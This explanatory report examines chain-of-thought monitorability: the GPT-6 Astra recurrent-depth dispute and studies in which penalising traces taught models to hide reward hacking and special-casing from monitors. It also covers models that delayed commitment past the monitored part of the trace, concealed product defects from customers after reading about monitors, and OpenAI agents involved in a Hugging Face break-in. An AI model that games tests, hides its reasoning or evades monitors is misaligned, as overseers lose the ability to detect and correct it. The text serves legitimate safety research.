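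Astra could follow the instruction because it didn't need its trace to recall the name. A controllability score therefore partly measures no-trace capability. Korbak, who had joined OpenAI by then, reported that controllability and no-trace capability were strongly correlated across a few generations of models. Mowshowitz points out that the comparison by length may understate the change, because Astra compresses its reasoning. A thousand tokens from Astra can contain more working than a thousand from an older model.

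UK AISI's own test found a similar trend. Astra followed the instruction in 93% of samples and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. But control still declines as traces get longer, and 凤凰网科技 reports that even recent models struggle to leave out specified content throughout a trace of tens of thousands of words. It adds that AISI's finding applies to models given explicit instructions, and that AISI gave no figures for how often models control their traces this way in ordinary use.

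The effect of reinforcement learning on controllability is unclear. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI's March 2026 study found that reinforcement learning reduced it. Korbak later reported that Astra's controllability rose during reinforcement learning, unlike that of earlier models, but neither finding shows why Astra differed.

### Pretraining and architecture

During pretraining, the stage before reinforcement learning, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. A better-pretrained model can recognise at once what an older model would have to work out over several lines, much as someone who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 doesn't have to add up twelve twelves.

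In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives this as one of three reasons why OpenAI can rely less on monitoring traces. The others are that models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that their reasoning increasingly mixes with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise. Pachocki adds that pretraining poses a particular problem because an overseer who reads traces can monitor the capability a model gains from written reasoning, but may never see a misaligned tendency that doesn't depend on the trace.

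Architecture can have a similar effect. With recurrent depth, a model passes the same text through some of its layers several times before it writes the next token. A 100-layer model that uses all its layers twice can carry out as many consecutive steps as a 200-layer model. This increases the opaque serial depth that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed measuring.

A model that makes a few passes still needs a trace for long computations, but one that makes hundreds might do most of its reasoning before writing a word. Safety researchers often call this kind of reasoning "neuralese".

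### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in Astra, citing a person familiar with the model's development. According to Fortune (2026), this made the model more efficient and led it to express less of its reasoning in natural language. The news alarmed safety researchers, some of whom reacted before OpenAI published its own measurements.

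Pachocki responded that the depth of OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. OpenAI has confirmed less about Astra's architecture than people sometimes implied when arguing about it.

| Claim about Astra | Status |
|---|---|
| It uses recurrent depth | The Information reported it. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI acknowledges limited use, but quotes no OpenAI statement that names the technique |
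| Its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's | Pachocki stated this publicly |
| It reasons in neuralese | Micah Carroll, an OpenAI researcher, denied it |
| It is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI confirmed it in the system card |
| Its architecture caused the drop | Korbak said OpenAI believes otherwise, but some critics remain sceptical |

OpenAI argues that the drop came mainly from greater capability, not from the architecture or direct pressure on the traces. In OpenAI's ordinary monitorability tests, Astra wrote shorter and less informative traces, and at medium effort more of them were very short or empty. OpenAI says this is because Astra has less need to put its reasoning into words and is less inclined to do so. When Astra wrote longer traces, its monitorability mostly recovered, though in a few tests the traces were still less faithful or harder to read.

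OpenAI also found that monitors that saw only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. This was partly a real gain, since in some tests Astra's answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But it was also partly because Astra was worse at concealment. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra usually hid them more clumsily.

OpenAI also saw no evidence that Astra could hide necessary reasoning in ordinary text. It concluded that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that don't need a trace. Mowshowitz's notebook comparison is a counterargument, because a model can use its trace openly for the harmless parts of a task and leave only the incriminating step unwritten.

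Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, was alarmed that Astra seemed able to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". He was more worried that OpenAI or its rivals would increase the number of passes until traces were almost useless. Greenblatt had helped to investigate the July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and said the investigation had relied heavily on the agents' traces.

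Others were less worried about Astra itself. Thomas Larsen, of the AI Futures Project, called Pachocki's statement great news because it suggested only a small increase in depth. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind wasn't too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective number of layers, but feared it would lead step by step to models with many more passes.

Mowshowitz doubts that capability explains the whole decline. Based on Astra's general ability, he would have expected a no-trace horizon of 5 to 9 minutes, well short of AISI's first estimate. He also notes that monitorability fell most in tests where the model had something to hide, such as those involving destructive actions. He suggests two possible causes besides the architecture. OpenAI may have accidentally put pressure on the traces, or pretraining data may now contain many descriptions of developers reading them.

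Pachocki's comparison with GPT-4 doesn't establish how much Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol differ in depth, which is the relevant comparison. If Sol had half GPT-4's depth and Astra had twice GPT-4's depth, both would be within a factor of two of GPT-4, but Astra would be four times as deep as Sol. OpenAI hasn't said where either model falls in that range.

The correlation between no-trace capability and controllability doesn't rule out architecture as an explanation either. Extra passes would themselves raise no-trace capability, so the capability and architecture explanations overlap. A better test would be to train otherwise similar models with different numbers of passes and compare their no-trace horizons and monitorability.

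There is good evidence for OpenAI's account of the shorter traces, but not yet for its claim that the architecture had little to do with them. If OpenAI is right, the outlook is worse in one respect, because a developer can remove extra passes or stop accidental grading but can't easily keep a model from getting better at ordinary thinking.

### Losing the trace without pressure from oversight

In the accounting models, a record gets worse because someone uses it to judge people. A reasoning trace can also become less useful because the model no longer needs it. Suppose a bakery manager counts unsold loaves every evening to plan the next day's baking. After some years she can plan just as well from experience, so she stops counting. Head office loses the record even though no one's bonus depended on it.

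A trace can become less useful for thinking and for oversight at the same time. Once a model can do a task in its activations, the trace contributes little to the thinking and is less likely to contain anything an overseer could learn from. This can happen even if no monitor influences training.

Models don't stop needing a trace on every task at once. Harder problems still need written working, and developers keep giving models longer projects. But a long project can contain short decisions that need no trace. For a harmful decision that would take a person ten minutes' thought, raising the horizon from 3 to 19 minutes raises the chance that the model gets it right without a trace from about 34% to 59%, on the fitted curve with k held at 0.55. A model working for days could make many such decisions and write down only the harmless work between them.

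Minutes of puzzle-solving may not correspond to minutes of planning, so these percentages are only illustrative. But they show why a less informative trace doesn't prove that a developer graded it. A newer, more capable model might have written less even without grading, so to measure the damage from grading, researchers need to compare a model whose traces were graded with a similar one whose traces weren't.

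## What happens when the trace itself is graded

Several research groups have compared training runs with and without a reward that depends on the trace. Grading the traces usually made them worse evidence of misconduct, although in some experiments it first reduced the misconduct itself.

### The argument in four premises

The case against grading rests on four premises.

1. Grading rewards a change in the trace.
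2. The trace can change while the behaviour stays the same.
3. Training finds that change more easily than it finds better behaviour.
4. The monitor can't tell the two apart.

If all four hold, training teaches the model to hide its misconduct, which then appears from the monitor's reports to have stopped. If any of them fails, grading may do no harm and may even improve the model's behaviour.

When a developer grades the trace, the model's reward is

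R(output) + λ · R(trace),

where λ sets how much the trace counts. In the working-days task, R(output) might be 1 if the function passes the five tests and 0 if it fails. R(trace) might be −1 if a monitor flags the trace for planning to special-case the tests, and 0 otherwise.

Grading can reward a change in the trace only if λ is above zero and R(trace) varies among the responses to the same prompt. If the monitor flags all 16 responses or none of them, the penalty cancels out when the training algorithm subtracts the group's mean.

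But λ doesn't have to be large. Suppose all 16 responses pass the tests and the monitor flags 8 of them. The standard deviation of the rewards is then λ/2. After the algorithm divides by it, each flagged response has an advantage of −1 and each unflagged one has +1, whether λ is 0.01 or 10.

The other premises are about what the model could do instead of planning its shortcut openly. Suppose it has three strategies, with the following invented probabilities.

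| Strategy | Passes the tests | Flagged by the monitor | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-case openly | 100% | 90% | 1 − 0.9λ |
| Special-case without mentioning it | 90% | 10% | 0.9 − 0.1λ |
| Attempt a real solution | 60% | 5% | 0.6 − 0.05λ |

When the trace isn't graded, special-casing openly earns the most reward. Once λ rises above 1/8, special-casing without mentioning it earns more. Attempting a real solution becomes the best strategy only when λ is above 6, where the penalty for one flag exceeds the reward for six passes.

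More generally, a hidden shortcut earns more than honest work when

s − q > λ(c − f).

Here s is the chance that a hidden shortcut passes the tests, and q is the chance that an honest attempt does. The monitor flags the trace of a hidden shortcut with probability c and the trace of an honest attempt with probability f.

The trace can change while the behaviour stays the same only if s is high, because the model must be able to carry out the shortcut without revealing it in the trace. Training finds concealment more easily than better behaviour with the help of an s greater than q, but the model also has to try hidden shortcuts often enough for training to reinforce them. For the monitor to be unable to distinguish concealed shortcuts from honest work, c has to be close to f. If c equals f and s is greater than q, no penalty is large enough to make honest work the better strategy.

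A developer can also change the balance without grading the trace. Adding tests that catch special-casing lowers s, and choosing problems within the model's ability raises q.

### Training models that can cheat

The founding result comes from *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). Baker and colleagues at OpenAI trained a reasoning model on programming tasks that it could pass by cheating, while a weaker model, GPT-4o, monitored its traces. They then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward.

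A moderate amount of this training made the model both more capable and better behaved. With more of it, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its traces no longer revealed that it intended to. *A Near-Zero Monitor Readout Is Not Evidence of Behavioral Control* (Zhou and Tao, 2026) summarises the result as showing that a penalty can suppress visible evidence of misbehaviour faster than the misbehaviour itself. OpenAI proposed training only against monitors without access to the trace, but *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* shows that this can also cause obfuscation.

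In their information-theory paper, first released in February 2026, Anwar and colleagues ran a similar test on three tasks. They used models with about 7 billion parameters, far smaller than leading developers' models. Each task had a flaw that let the model earn the task reward without doing the work.

| Task | What earned the task reward | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Write a short Python function | Passing two visible tests | Special-case the two tests |
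| Solve a hard mathematics problem | The correct answer or any negative number | Give a negative number |
| Translate a theorem into Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics | A statement that compiles | Write a trivial statement |

The researchers checked for the shortcuts using a third test for the code, the correct answers for the mathematics, and a language model that judged whether each Lean statement matched the original theorem. None of these checks affected the reward.

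They also made sure the models would discover the shortcuts. They trained the coding model on a few examples of special-casing, put hints about negative answers in the mathematics prompt and kept only problems that an older model had solved in at most 10% of attempts.

In one version of the training, the model received only the task reward. In another, it earned an additional reward when a monitor judged that the model wasn't cheating. The monitor was about as large as the model and read the prompt and the trace but not the output.

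On the coding task, the graded model cheated less during roughly the first 400 of 1,500 training steps. It then learned to evade the monitor and went back to cheating. On the mathematics and Lean tasks, grading made the monitor's accuracy fall faster and further than the task reward alone did. Cheating still rose with grading, though more slowly.

The coding result complicates the premise that training produces concealment more easily than better behaviour, because behaviour improved for the first few hundred steps. The most likely reason for the relapse is that hidden shortcuts passed the tests more often than real solutions did (the case where s > q), since both earn the same reward when they pass. A developer who stopped at step 400 could reasonably have concluded that grading worked.

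With the task reward alone (λ = 0), the monitor's accuracy also dropped sharply on the mathematics and Lean tasks. The models began to write traces that gave no sign of the shortcut in their outputs, even though nothing rewarded them for it. Grading made this existing problem worse, so comparing only the first and last traces of a graded model would overstate the effect of grading.

### Whether a better reader would notice

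If graded traces looked suspicious, a careful reader could still catch what the monitor missed. Anwar and colleagues had another language model rate the coverage of the traces from the end of training.

| Task | Coverage with the task reward alone (0–4) | Coverage with the trace graded too (0–4) |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.81 | 1.67 |
| Mathematics | 2.13 | 3.27 |
| Lean | 0.98 | 0.97 |

On the coding and mathematics tasks, grading made the traces look more complete but made the monitor less accurate. A plausible explanation is that a trace must show more work to pass for honest work, whether or not the output depends on it. An overseer who relied on ratings of completeness would have thought that grading had improved these traces.

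A more capable monitor could have caught some of the cheating, but perhaps not much. While the researchers graded the traces, the monitor's accuracy fell along with the estimated amount of information the traces carried about the outputs. The rank correlation between the two (1 if they always rise and fall together) was 0.93 for coding and 0.87 for mathematics. This suggests that much of the accuracy was lost because the traces contained less information, which no monitor could recover from them.

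For Lean, the correlation was about −0.1. The larger problem there may have been errors by the monitor, since it is hard to tell whether a formal statement captures a theorem.

These experiments show that all four premises can hold at once. They provide less evidence about how often they do, because the researchers planted the flaws and, in two of the tasks, pointed the models toward them.

### An accidental penalty at Google

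Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to a model's trace. Google cites this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their traces.

To estimate the effect, Google analysed a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

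| Measure | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of reward hacks that the trace didn't mention | 11.2% | 36.4% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Baseline | 26% higher |
| Hacking-related terms in traces | Baseline | 61% lower |

The model hacked more but mentioned it less in its trace. If the number of hacks rose by 26%, as the features associated with them did, there would be 126 hacks at the end of training for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned hacks would rise from about 11 to 46, while mentioned hacks would fall from about 89 to 80. A monitor that caught every mentioned hack and no others would have reported a 10% drop in hacking when hacking had risen by 26%.

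The 61% drop in hacking-related terms overstates how much the model concealed. The share of hacks mentioned in the traces fell from 88.8% to 63.6%, a relative drop of about 28%. The model may have mentioned many hacks more briefly, or discussed fewer hacks that it considered and then rejected.

Google also examined a comparable run in which it computed the penalty without the traces, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the change, because ordinary training on outputs would have affected both runs. But the comparison covers only two runs of one small model, and a different run length or a stronger penalty might have given quite different figures.

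Google's result is milder than those of Baker et al. and Anwar et al. At the end of training, the traces still mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks, so they remained useful to an overseer. Either the premise that the trace can change while the behaviour stays the same holds for only some hacks, or training ended before the model learned to carry out the rest without mentioning them.

That premise is probably becoming easier to satisfy. In March 2026, OpenAI found that larger models had more control over what their traces contained, but judged this unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since followed instructions about the content of its trace far more often than earlier models. Cheng reports that Gemini models tend to have more such control than OpenAI's, and that the older Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored highest for it in October 2026. A model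 that can keep a topic out of its trace when told to won't necessarily do so under a penalty, but it is more likely to produce the kind of trace that a penalty reinforces.

### Rewards that align and rewards that conflict

Grading the trace doesn't always lead to obfuscation, and earlier experiments gave inconsistent results. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026) proposed a way to predict the effect before training begins. They start from the observation that one part of the reward, R(trace), depends only on the words in the trace, while the other, R(output), affects the computation behind those words, because the model has to do whatever work produces a rewarded output.

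They sort pairs of rewards by whether an honest description of that work can also score well as a trace.

| Relation | Condition | Example | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | Writing a high-scoring trace makes the model do work that improves its output | Rewarding sound steps in a proof | Stays high or improves |
| Orthogonal | Some high-scoring traces accurately describe the work behind a high-scoring output | Rewarding traces written in capital letters | Little change |
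| In conflict | No high-scoring trace can describe the work behind a high-scoring output | Penalising any mention of a shortcut that the output reward favours | Falls |

A model that has to write in capitals can still state a plan to cheat. DeepSeek-AI's reward for keeping to one language also seems to be orthogonal, because a model can describe special-casing as well in English as in Chinese.

A conflict can arise without misconduct. In one experiment by Kaufmann and colleagues, a model had to track a series of coin flips. A penalty on trace length led it to abbreviate so heavily that a reader could no longer tell what it was tracking. Nobody had asked it to hide anything, but a trace short enough to score well couldn't set out the necessary steps clearly.

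Their other task involved code with a backdoor, a deliberate weakness that lets an attacker in. They classified each pair of rewards as conflicting, orthogonal or aligned, trained models on it, and measured how well a monitor performed. Monitorability fell sharply with conflicting rewards and stayed high with the other two types.

Conflicting rewards were also harder to train on. The models had a strong tendency to write down what they were doing, which took a lot of pressure to overcome. That may explain why some earlier experiments found no obfuscation even though the rewards favoured it. It also counts against the premise that training easily produces concealment, at least for models whose traces are open to begin with.

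The classification is useful to a developer because it requires only the task and the two rewards. But it is hard to apply when a task can be solved both honestly and dishonestly. In the working-days task, a real solution passes the tests and a trace describing it avoids the penalty, so the rewards need not conflict. They do conflict if the holiday rules are too complicated for the model, because special-casing is then the only way to pass.

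The coding experiment by Anwar and colleagues lies between these cases. The problems were basic and the model could have earned a high reward honestly, yet the graded model ended up hiding its shortcuts. Training won't necessarily settle on an honest trace just because one can score highly. A developer also needs to know how often honest attempts succeed compared with hidden shortcuts.

Kaufmann and colleagues assume that traces are transparent at the start of training and that the important computation happens in them. The classification is therefore less useful for tasks that a model can do without a trace.

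### Rewarding traces that help the monitor

In these experiments, a trace scored well if it raised no suspicion. A developer could instead reward traces that lead the monitor to the right verdict, even if it is unfavourable. R(trace) would then be +1 when the monitor is right about the output and −1 when it is wrong.

For outputs that pass the tests, the rewards in the working-days task would be as follows.

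| Response | Monitor's verdict | Reward for avoiding suspicion | Reward for a correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real solution | Honest | 1 | 1 + λ |
| Special-casing, planned openly | Cheating | 1 − λ | 1 + λ |
| Special-casing, unmentioned | Honest | 1 | 1 − λ |

Rewarding a correct verdict removes the incentive to hide a shortcut but doesn't discourage taking one, because a model that cheats openly receives as much reward as one that solves the problem.

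In *Reasoning Under Pressure*, MacDermott and colleagues (2025) measured monitorability by whether a monitor could use the trace to work out a hidden fact relevant to the task. They controlled for the model's accuracy on the task, because a model that has become worse at it may also write more confused traces. Penalising the monitor's accuracy made the traces less monitorable, while rewarding it brought only limited gains.

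The imbalance makes sense because a model can mislead a fixed monitor by finding just one kind of trace that the monitor misreads, while helping the monitor requires including the relevant information in a form it can use. If the monitor already does well, there is also little room for improvement.

This kind of reward also has a practical drawback: someone has to know the right verdict for every training example. For this reason, Anwar and colleagues, who used a similar reward as a benchmark, described it as an upper bound on what training with a monitor could achieve in practice. A developer who already knows which outputs cheat can usually penalise those outputs directly.

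### Comparison with a manager's report

The accounting model of a manager who inflates a profit report predicts the direction of these results. The weight λ corresponds to the bonus b, and the ease of taking a shortcut without writing it down corresponds to k, the ease of manipulation, so distortion should increase with both.

On the mathematics and Lean tasks, traces became misleading even when λ was zero. The model doesn't explain this. It predicts no distortion when b is zero, because a manager with no bonus has no reason to inflate the report. Whatever caused the change, the developer can't prevent it just by leaving the trace out of the reward.

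Concealment is also harder to correct for than exaggeration. An evaluator who knows how much managers exaggerate can allow for it. An overseer who knows that a model hides a third of its hacks can correct the estimated total, if that share stays the same, but still can't tell which unflagged responses are hacks and so doesn't know which actions to block.

### A monitor that reports nothing

Suppose a model special-cases in 30% of its responses. The monitor flags 80% of those responses and 5% of the honest ones, so it flags 27.5% of responses overall. The developer then starts grading the traces, and after some training the monitor flags only 5% of responses.

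Grading may have stopped the model from special-casing, in which case every remaining flag is a false alarm. Or the model may special-case as often as before but write traces that the monitor flags only 5% of the time, the same rate as for honest work. The monitor flags 5% of all responses in either case, so the developer can't tell from the flags which has happened.

The same reasoning applies to a single response. If a monitor doesn't flag a response, then

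odds of cheating after no flag = odds before × (1 − c) / (1 − f),

where c is now the monitor's chance of flagging any response that cheats and f is still its chance of flagging an honest one. Before grading, the fraction is 0.2/0.95, or about 0.21, and an unflagged response has about an 8% chance of being special-cased. After the concealment in the example, the fraction is 1. An unflagged response has a 30% chance of being special-cased, exactly as if nobody had consulted the monitor.

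This matters most when a monitor checks an agent's actions in advance, because any action it doesn't flag goes ahead.

Grading the trace can change a monitor's detection rate, so testing the monitor before training doesn't solve the problem. Zhou and Tao showed this with an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote short Python functions. The model's reward depended on one visible test, and the researchers used other tests, hidden from the model, to identify functions that special-cased the visible one.

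Two of their monitors measured how early the model settled on its answer. They cut the trace short, made the model answer immediately, and checked whether that answer matched the one it gave after the full trace. One monitor cut the trace at five points and the other only at a quarter of its length. Settling early is a sign of cheating on this task because a model that intends to store the expected result can do so from the start.

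Before training, both monitors distinguished cheating from other responses moderately well. Given one of each, they ranked the pair correctly about three-quarters of the time. Zhou and Tao then trained three models with each monitor, penalising early commitment and changing only the random seed between runs.

| Penalty | Median score at the end of each run | Share of outputs that cheated in each run |
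|---|---|---|
| None (one run) | 1 | 98% |
| Five cuts | 0 | 16%, 88%, 94% |
| One cut | 0 | 9%, 13%, 93% |

A score of 0 suggests that the model didn't settle on its answer early. All six penalised models had a median of 0, but three of them cheated in about 90% of their outputs. Those three had learned to delay committing to the shortcut until after the part of the trace that the monitor examined. Averages were no more helpful. With one cut, the model that cheated most had the lowest average score, 0.02, compared with 0.13 and 0.15 for the other two.

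A third monitor read the model's activations. Before training, when the researchers took its score at the end of the code, it had performed slightly better than the others. During training, they took the score at a later position, after an added question about whether the model had responded truthfully. Its score there was almost zero from the first recorded step, and all three models ended up cheating at least 95% of the time. The score was low because the monitor did not work at that position, not because the models were concealing their cheating.

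The researchers also tried a language model as a monitor, giving it the problem, the visible test, the trace and the code. It ranked pairs correctly 50.5% of the time, barely above chance, so they didn't use it in training. A developer who deployed this monitor without testing it might have taken a lack of strong warnings as reassurance.

Zhou and Tao favoured cheating by putting little weight on a standard penalty that keeps a model close to its original behaviour. In the earlier experiments they adapted, which monitored activations, models became honest when both this penalty and the monitor's penalty were strong enough. This fits the inequality, since a large λ can give honest work a higher reward than cheating as long as the monitor still flags cheating more often than honesty. The failures in the table may therefore not be typical. They show only that the same low score can accompany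 very different behaviour.

The hidden tests revealed which models were cheating, and Zhou and Tao conclude that developers need a check like this on behaviour, one that doesn't depend on the monitor. For short Python functions, a few extra tests are enough. For the Lean task, Anwar and colleagues had no easy and fully reliable way to check whether a statement matched its theorem, so they had to rely on another language model. Monitors are most useful on tasks like this, where developers are also least able to tell whether a monitor that flags nothing has missed cheating.

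## How training changes the trace when nobody grades it

Google and OpenAI both try to base rewards and penalties only on the output, not on the trace. This prevents some damage. When Google computed its penalty for shortcuts without using the traces, the model's traces mentioned its reward hacks about as often as before. But training can still change a trace that no reward depends on, because it changes the model that writes the trace.

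### Rewards on outputs

Let x be the prompt, z the trace and o the output. The model writes the trace with probability π(z | x) and then the output with probability π(o | x, z). Reinforcement learning moves the model's weights in the direction

E[ R(o) · (∇ log π(z | x) + ∇ log π(o | x, z)) ].

E is an average over responses, and each ∇ term is the change in the weights that would make its piece of text more likely. The reward R depends only on the output, but it multiplies both terms, so a trace becomes more likely if well-rewarded outputs tend to follow it.

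Suppose the model in the working-days task also has to explain its code to the user. A grading program receives only the explanation and rewards it if nothing in it looks suspicious. All 16 responses special-case the tests, but only eight of the traces state the plan. A model that has written down the plan is more likely to reveal it in the explanation, so 4 of those eight responses earn the reward, compared with 7 of the other eight. The traces that state the plan then have an average advantage of about −0.4, and the others about +0.4. Training therefore makes traces that omit the plan more common, even though the grading program never received a trace.

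The shared weights provide another path, because a habit of looking harmless can carry over from outputs to traces.

Drori and colleagues (2025) identified both paths in *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* and showed that training on outputs alone can obfuscate traces. Anwar and colleagues note that a 2026 paper by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues found that the obfuscation can generalise to unseen tasks. Developers therefore can't assume that it will affect only the tasks where they used the output grader.

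These findings show that spillover can happen and spread, but they don't show how much it matters in a leading model. Anwar and colleagues saw large drops in monitor accuracy with the task reward alone, but in models with about 7 billion parameters.

The best evidence from larger models is reassuring. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's main training runs, for early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Neither run put direct pressure on the style or content of the traces. Average monitorability rose early in both runs and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked dip midway through the Codex Max run. These changes largely tracked the length of the traces.

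In the o3 run, monitorability fell on three artificial tests. On two of them, the traces had probably become shorter, and on the third, the behaviour had become too rare to measure well. Guan and colleagues stress that two runs is a small sample.

They also rewarded a model the size of o4-mini for keeping three topics, including reward hacking, out of its traces. Grading the trace is a more direct pressure than spillover, but monitorability fell in only one of 13 evaluations, and only slightly. The researchers suspect that the topics seldom came up in training, which would have left little to penalise. The result suggests that narrow pressure doesn't always lead to wider obfuscation, though it doesn't contradict Mitrani Hadida and colleagues.

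How training affects the trace depends largely on what the output reward measures. If the reward comes only from running tests on the model's code, a trace that leaves out the model's reasoning gets no more reward than one that states it, unless leaving it out helps the code pass. Rewarding how an output looks is riskier, and can produce outputs that mislead a monitor even if the trace doesn't change. While monitoring OpenAI's training runs, Guan and colleagues found a few cases in which text in a model's final response fooled their monitors. The model appeared to have written that text to fool a reward model.

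A developer can partly remedy this by applying the reward for correctness to both terms of the equation and the reward for appearance only to the output term. The reward for appearance then no longer reinforces particular traces, but the trace and the output still share weights, which only using a separate model for each would avoid.

### Penalties on length

Developers have reason to train for shorter traces, because they pay for every token a model writes and a trace has to fit within the amount of text the model can process at once. Guan and colleagues point out that ordinary language is not the most compact code available, so a model trained this way may drop whatever it doesn't need for the answer, such as the remark in the working-days trace about skipping the holidays.

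In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar and colleagues measured what a length penalty does to GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. They trained it on graduate-level science questions in groups of eight responses. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong one 0. If all eight answers were correct, any response longer than the group's median lost

(length − median) / (longest − median).

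If the median length was 600 tokens and the maximum was 1,000, an 800-token response would lose half its reward. The penalty applied only when every answer in the group was correct.

| | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median trace on science questions (tokens) | 681 | 315 | 230 |
| Monitorability, science questions (0–4) | 3.79 | 3.62 | 3.48 |
| Monitorability, competition mathematics (0–4) | 3.87 | 3.73 | 3.63 |
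| Monitorability, broad academic questions (0–4) | 3.96 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Accuracy, science questions | 50.4% | 46.5% | 44.3% |
| Accuracy, competition mathematics | 77.9% | 60.8% | 58.8% |

The monitorability score combines ratings of legibility and coverage. On the science questions, the traces became two-thirds shorter but their score fell by only 8%, which suggests that much of the missing text was padding. But accuracy in mathematics, which wasn't part of the training, fell by 19 percentage points, so the model had probably also lost steps it needed.

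Another of their tests counts against the idea that the penalty removed only padding. The researchers measured the share of passages that changed the probability of the model's final answer by more than 10 percentage points. That share should have risen if the penalty had removed padding first, but it showed no clear change, at 29% before the penalty and 26% after.

The penalty also gave the model more control over its traces. It followed instructions about their content 3.2% of the time before training and 9.1% afterward. Shorter traces offer fewer chances to break an instruction, but the figure was still 6.1% after adjusting for length.

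The ratings come from ordinary exam questions, so they don't measure how much misconduct a monitor would miss. A small average loss could still matter if the remarks a monitor needs are among the first to disappear. But a shorter trace isn't always less candid. Experiments with planted hints have given conflicting results for small models trained with length penalties, partly because researchers disagree about whether mentioning a hint counts as admitting to using it.

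Anwar and colleagues recovered part of the loss with further training. A developer can also have the model produce longer traces. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model set to think for longer could roughly match a larger model that thought briefly, and was easier to monitor. The smaller model used more computing power overall, and they call this extra computation a monitorability tax.

Output length doesn't fully explain the drop in monitorability, though. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol at most output lengths, even when monitors could also see the model's actions.

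### Learning about monitors from documents

Even a model whose traces nobody grades may become more guarded if it learns from documents that developers monitor them.

Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested this in *Training on Documents About Monitoring Leads to CoT Obfuscation* (2026). They trained models to conceal product defects from customers. They then trained one copy of each model on documents about a monitor that reads traces, and another copy on more documents about concealment. No document contained an example of a guarded trace, and no reward depended on the traces.

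Undetected deception rose in all eight models the researchers tested. In GPT-OSS-120B, it rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of the cases in which the product had a defect. The model deceived customers less often when the researchers turned its reasoning off, so it was still doing some of its thinking in writing. Anwar and colleagues reproduced the training with the same model. When the product had a defect, their version denied it 55.6% of the time, and a monitor caught only 39.5% of the denials.

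The effect was weaker on a harder task, in which the model had to write out more of its reasoning to carry out the harmful action. At the steps where it took that action, detection fell by 7.4%, compared with 22.5% at other steps. This fits the argument that models find it harder to hide reasoning they need. Models with more control over their traces also hid more, with a correlation of 0.80, although eight models are too few to estimate the correlation precisely.

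These effects are large, but Haskins and colleagues had already trained the models to deceive, so the experiment is evidence about how a deceptive model might use knowledge of a monitor, not about whether that knowledge makes a model deceptive. The documents were also far more concentrated than they would be in ordinary pretraining, and the monitor was simpler than the best available. The models may even have learned to avoid a topic without reasoning about the monitor. Haskins and colleagues therefore present the result as showing that these effects are possible, not that they are likely in today's models.

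Models may benefit less from knowing about other kinds of monitors. *Out of Context Obfuscation* examined probes, which read a model's activations instead of its trace, using models with 14 to 70 billion parameters. To evade a probe, the models needed a specific method and a strong incentive as well as knowledge of the probe.

Leading models have begun to react to monitors. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models struggled to control their traces even when they knew they were being monitored. Gizmodo reported that by September, OpenAI's system card for Astra described an evaluation in which just mentioning a monitor could make the model shorten its trace disproportionately. Astra was reacting to a prompt, so this doesn't show that it had learned the habit from documents.

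A model can also learn to think about oversight without reading about it. OpenAI found that during some reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, o3 and newer models increasingly reasoned about how they were being graded or overseen. Researchers discovered this by reading the traces, but if the reasoning later disappeared from them, the researchers couldn't assume that it had stopped.

Haskins and colleagues suggest keeping documents about monitoring out of pretraining data, or making models less able to control their traces. Filtering will be difficult because news reports as well as research now cover monitoring. In their reproduction, Anwar and colleagues reversed much of the damage with further training.

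### Choosing between versions of a model

A developer who keeps traces out of the reward may still read them before deciding which version of a model to release. The number of incidents a monitor reports depends on how often a version misbehaves and how often its traces reveal the misbehavior. A version can therefore look good because it behaves well or because it writes less in its traces.

Suppose a team has eight versions of a model. The rate of misconduct and the share of it that the traces reveal each vary independently by about 30% from one version to another. If the team keeps the version with the fewest reports of misconduct, that version will typically have about 45% fewer reports than average but only about 26% less misconduct. The rest of the drop in reports comes from less revealing traces. With 100 versions to choose from, the chosen version would typically have about 65% fewer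 reports and 41% less misconduct. If all the versions misbehaved equally often, less revealing traces would account for the whole drop.

The choice still reduces misconduct in the first two cases. A single choice puts little pressure on traces, because picking one of eight versions conveys at most three bits of information (log₂ 8 = 3).

The evidence for this argument is so far indirect. Developers can certainly select among model versions. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before internal use. OpenAI's system card reports how often Astra reasons in its traces about grading and monitoring, and a later revision stresses that this measure covers only what the model puts into words. Neither document shows that OpenAI rejected a version because of its traces, or that such choices made traces less informative.

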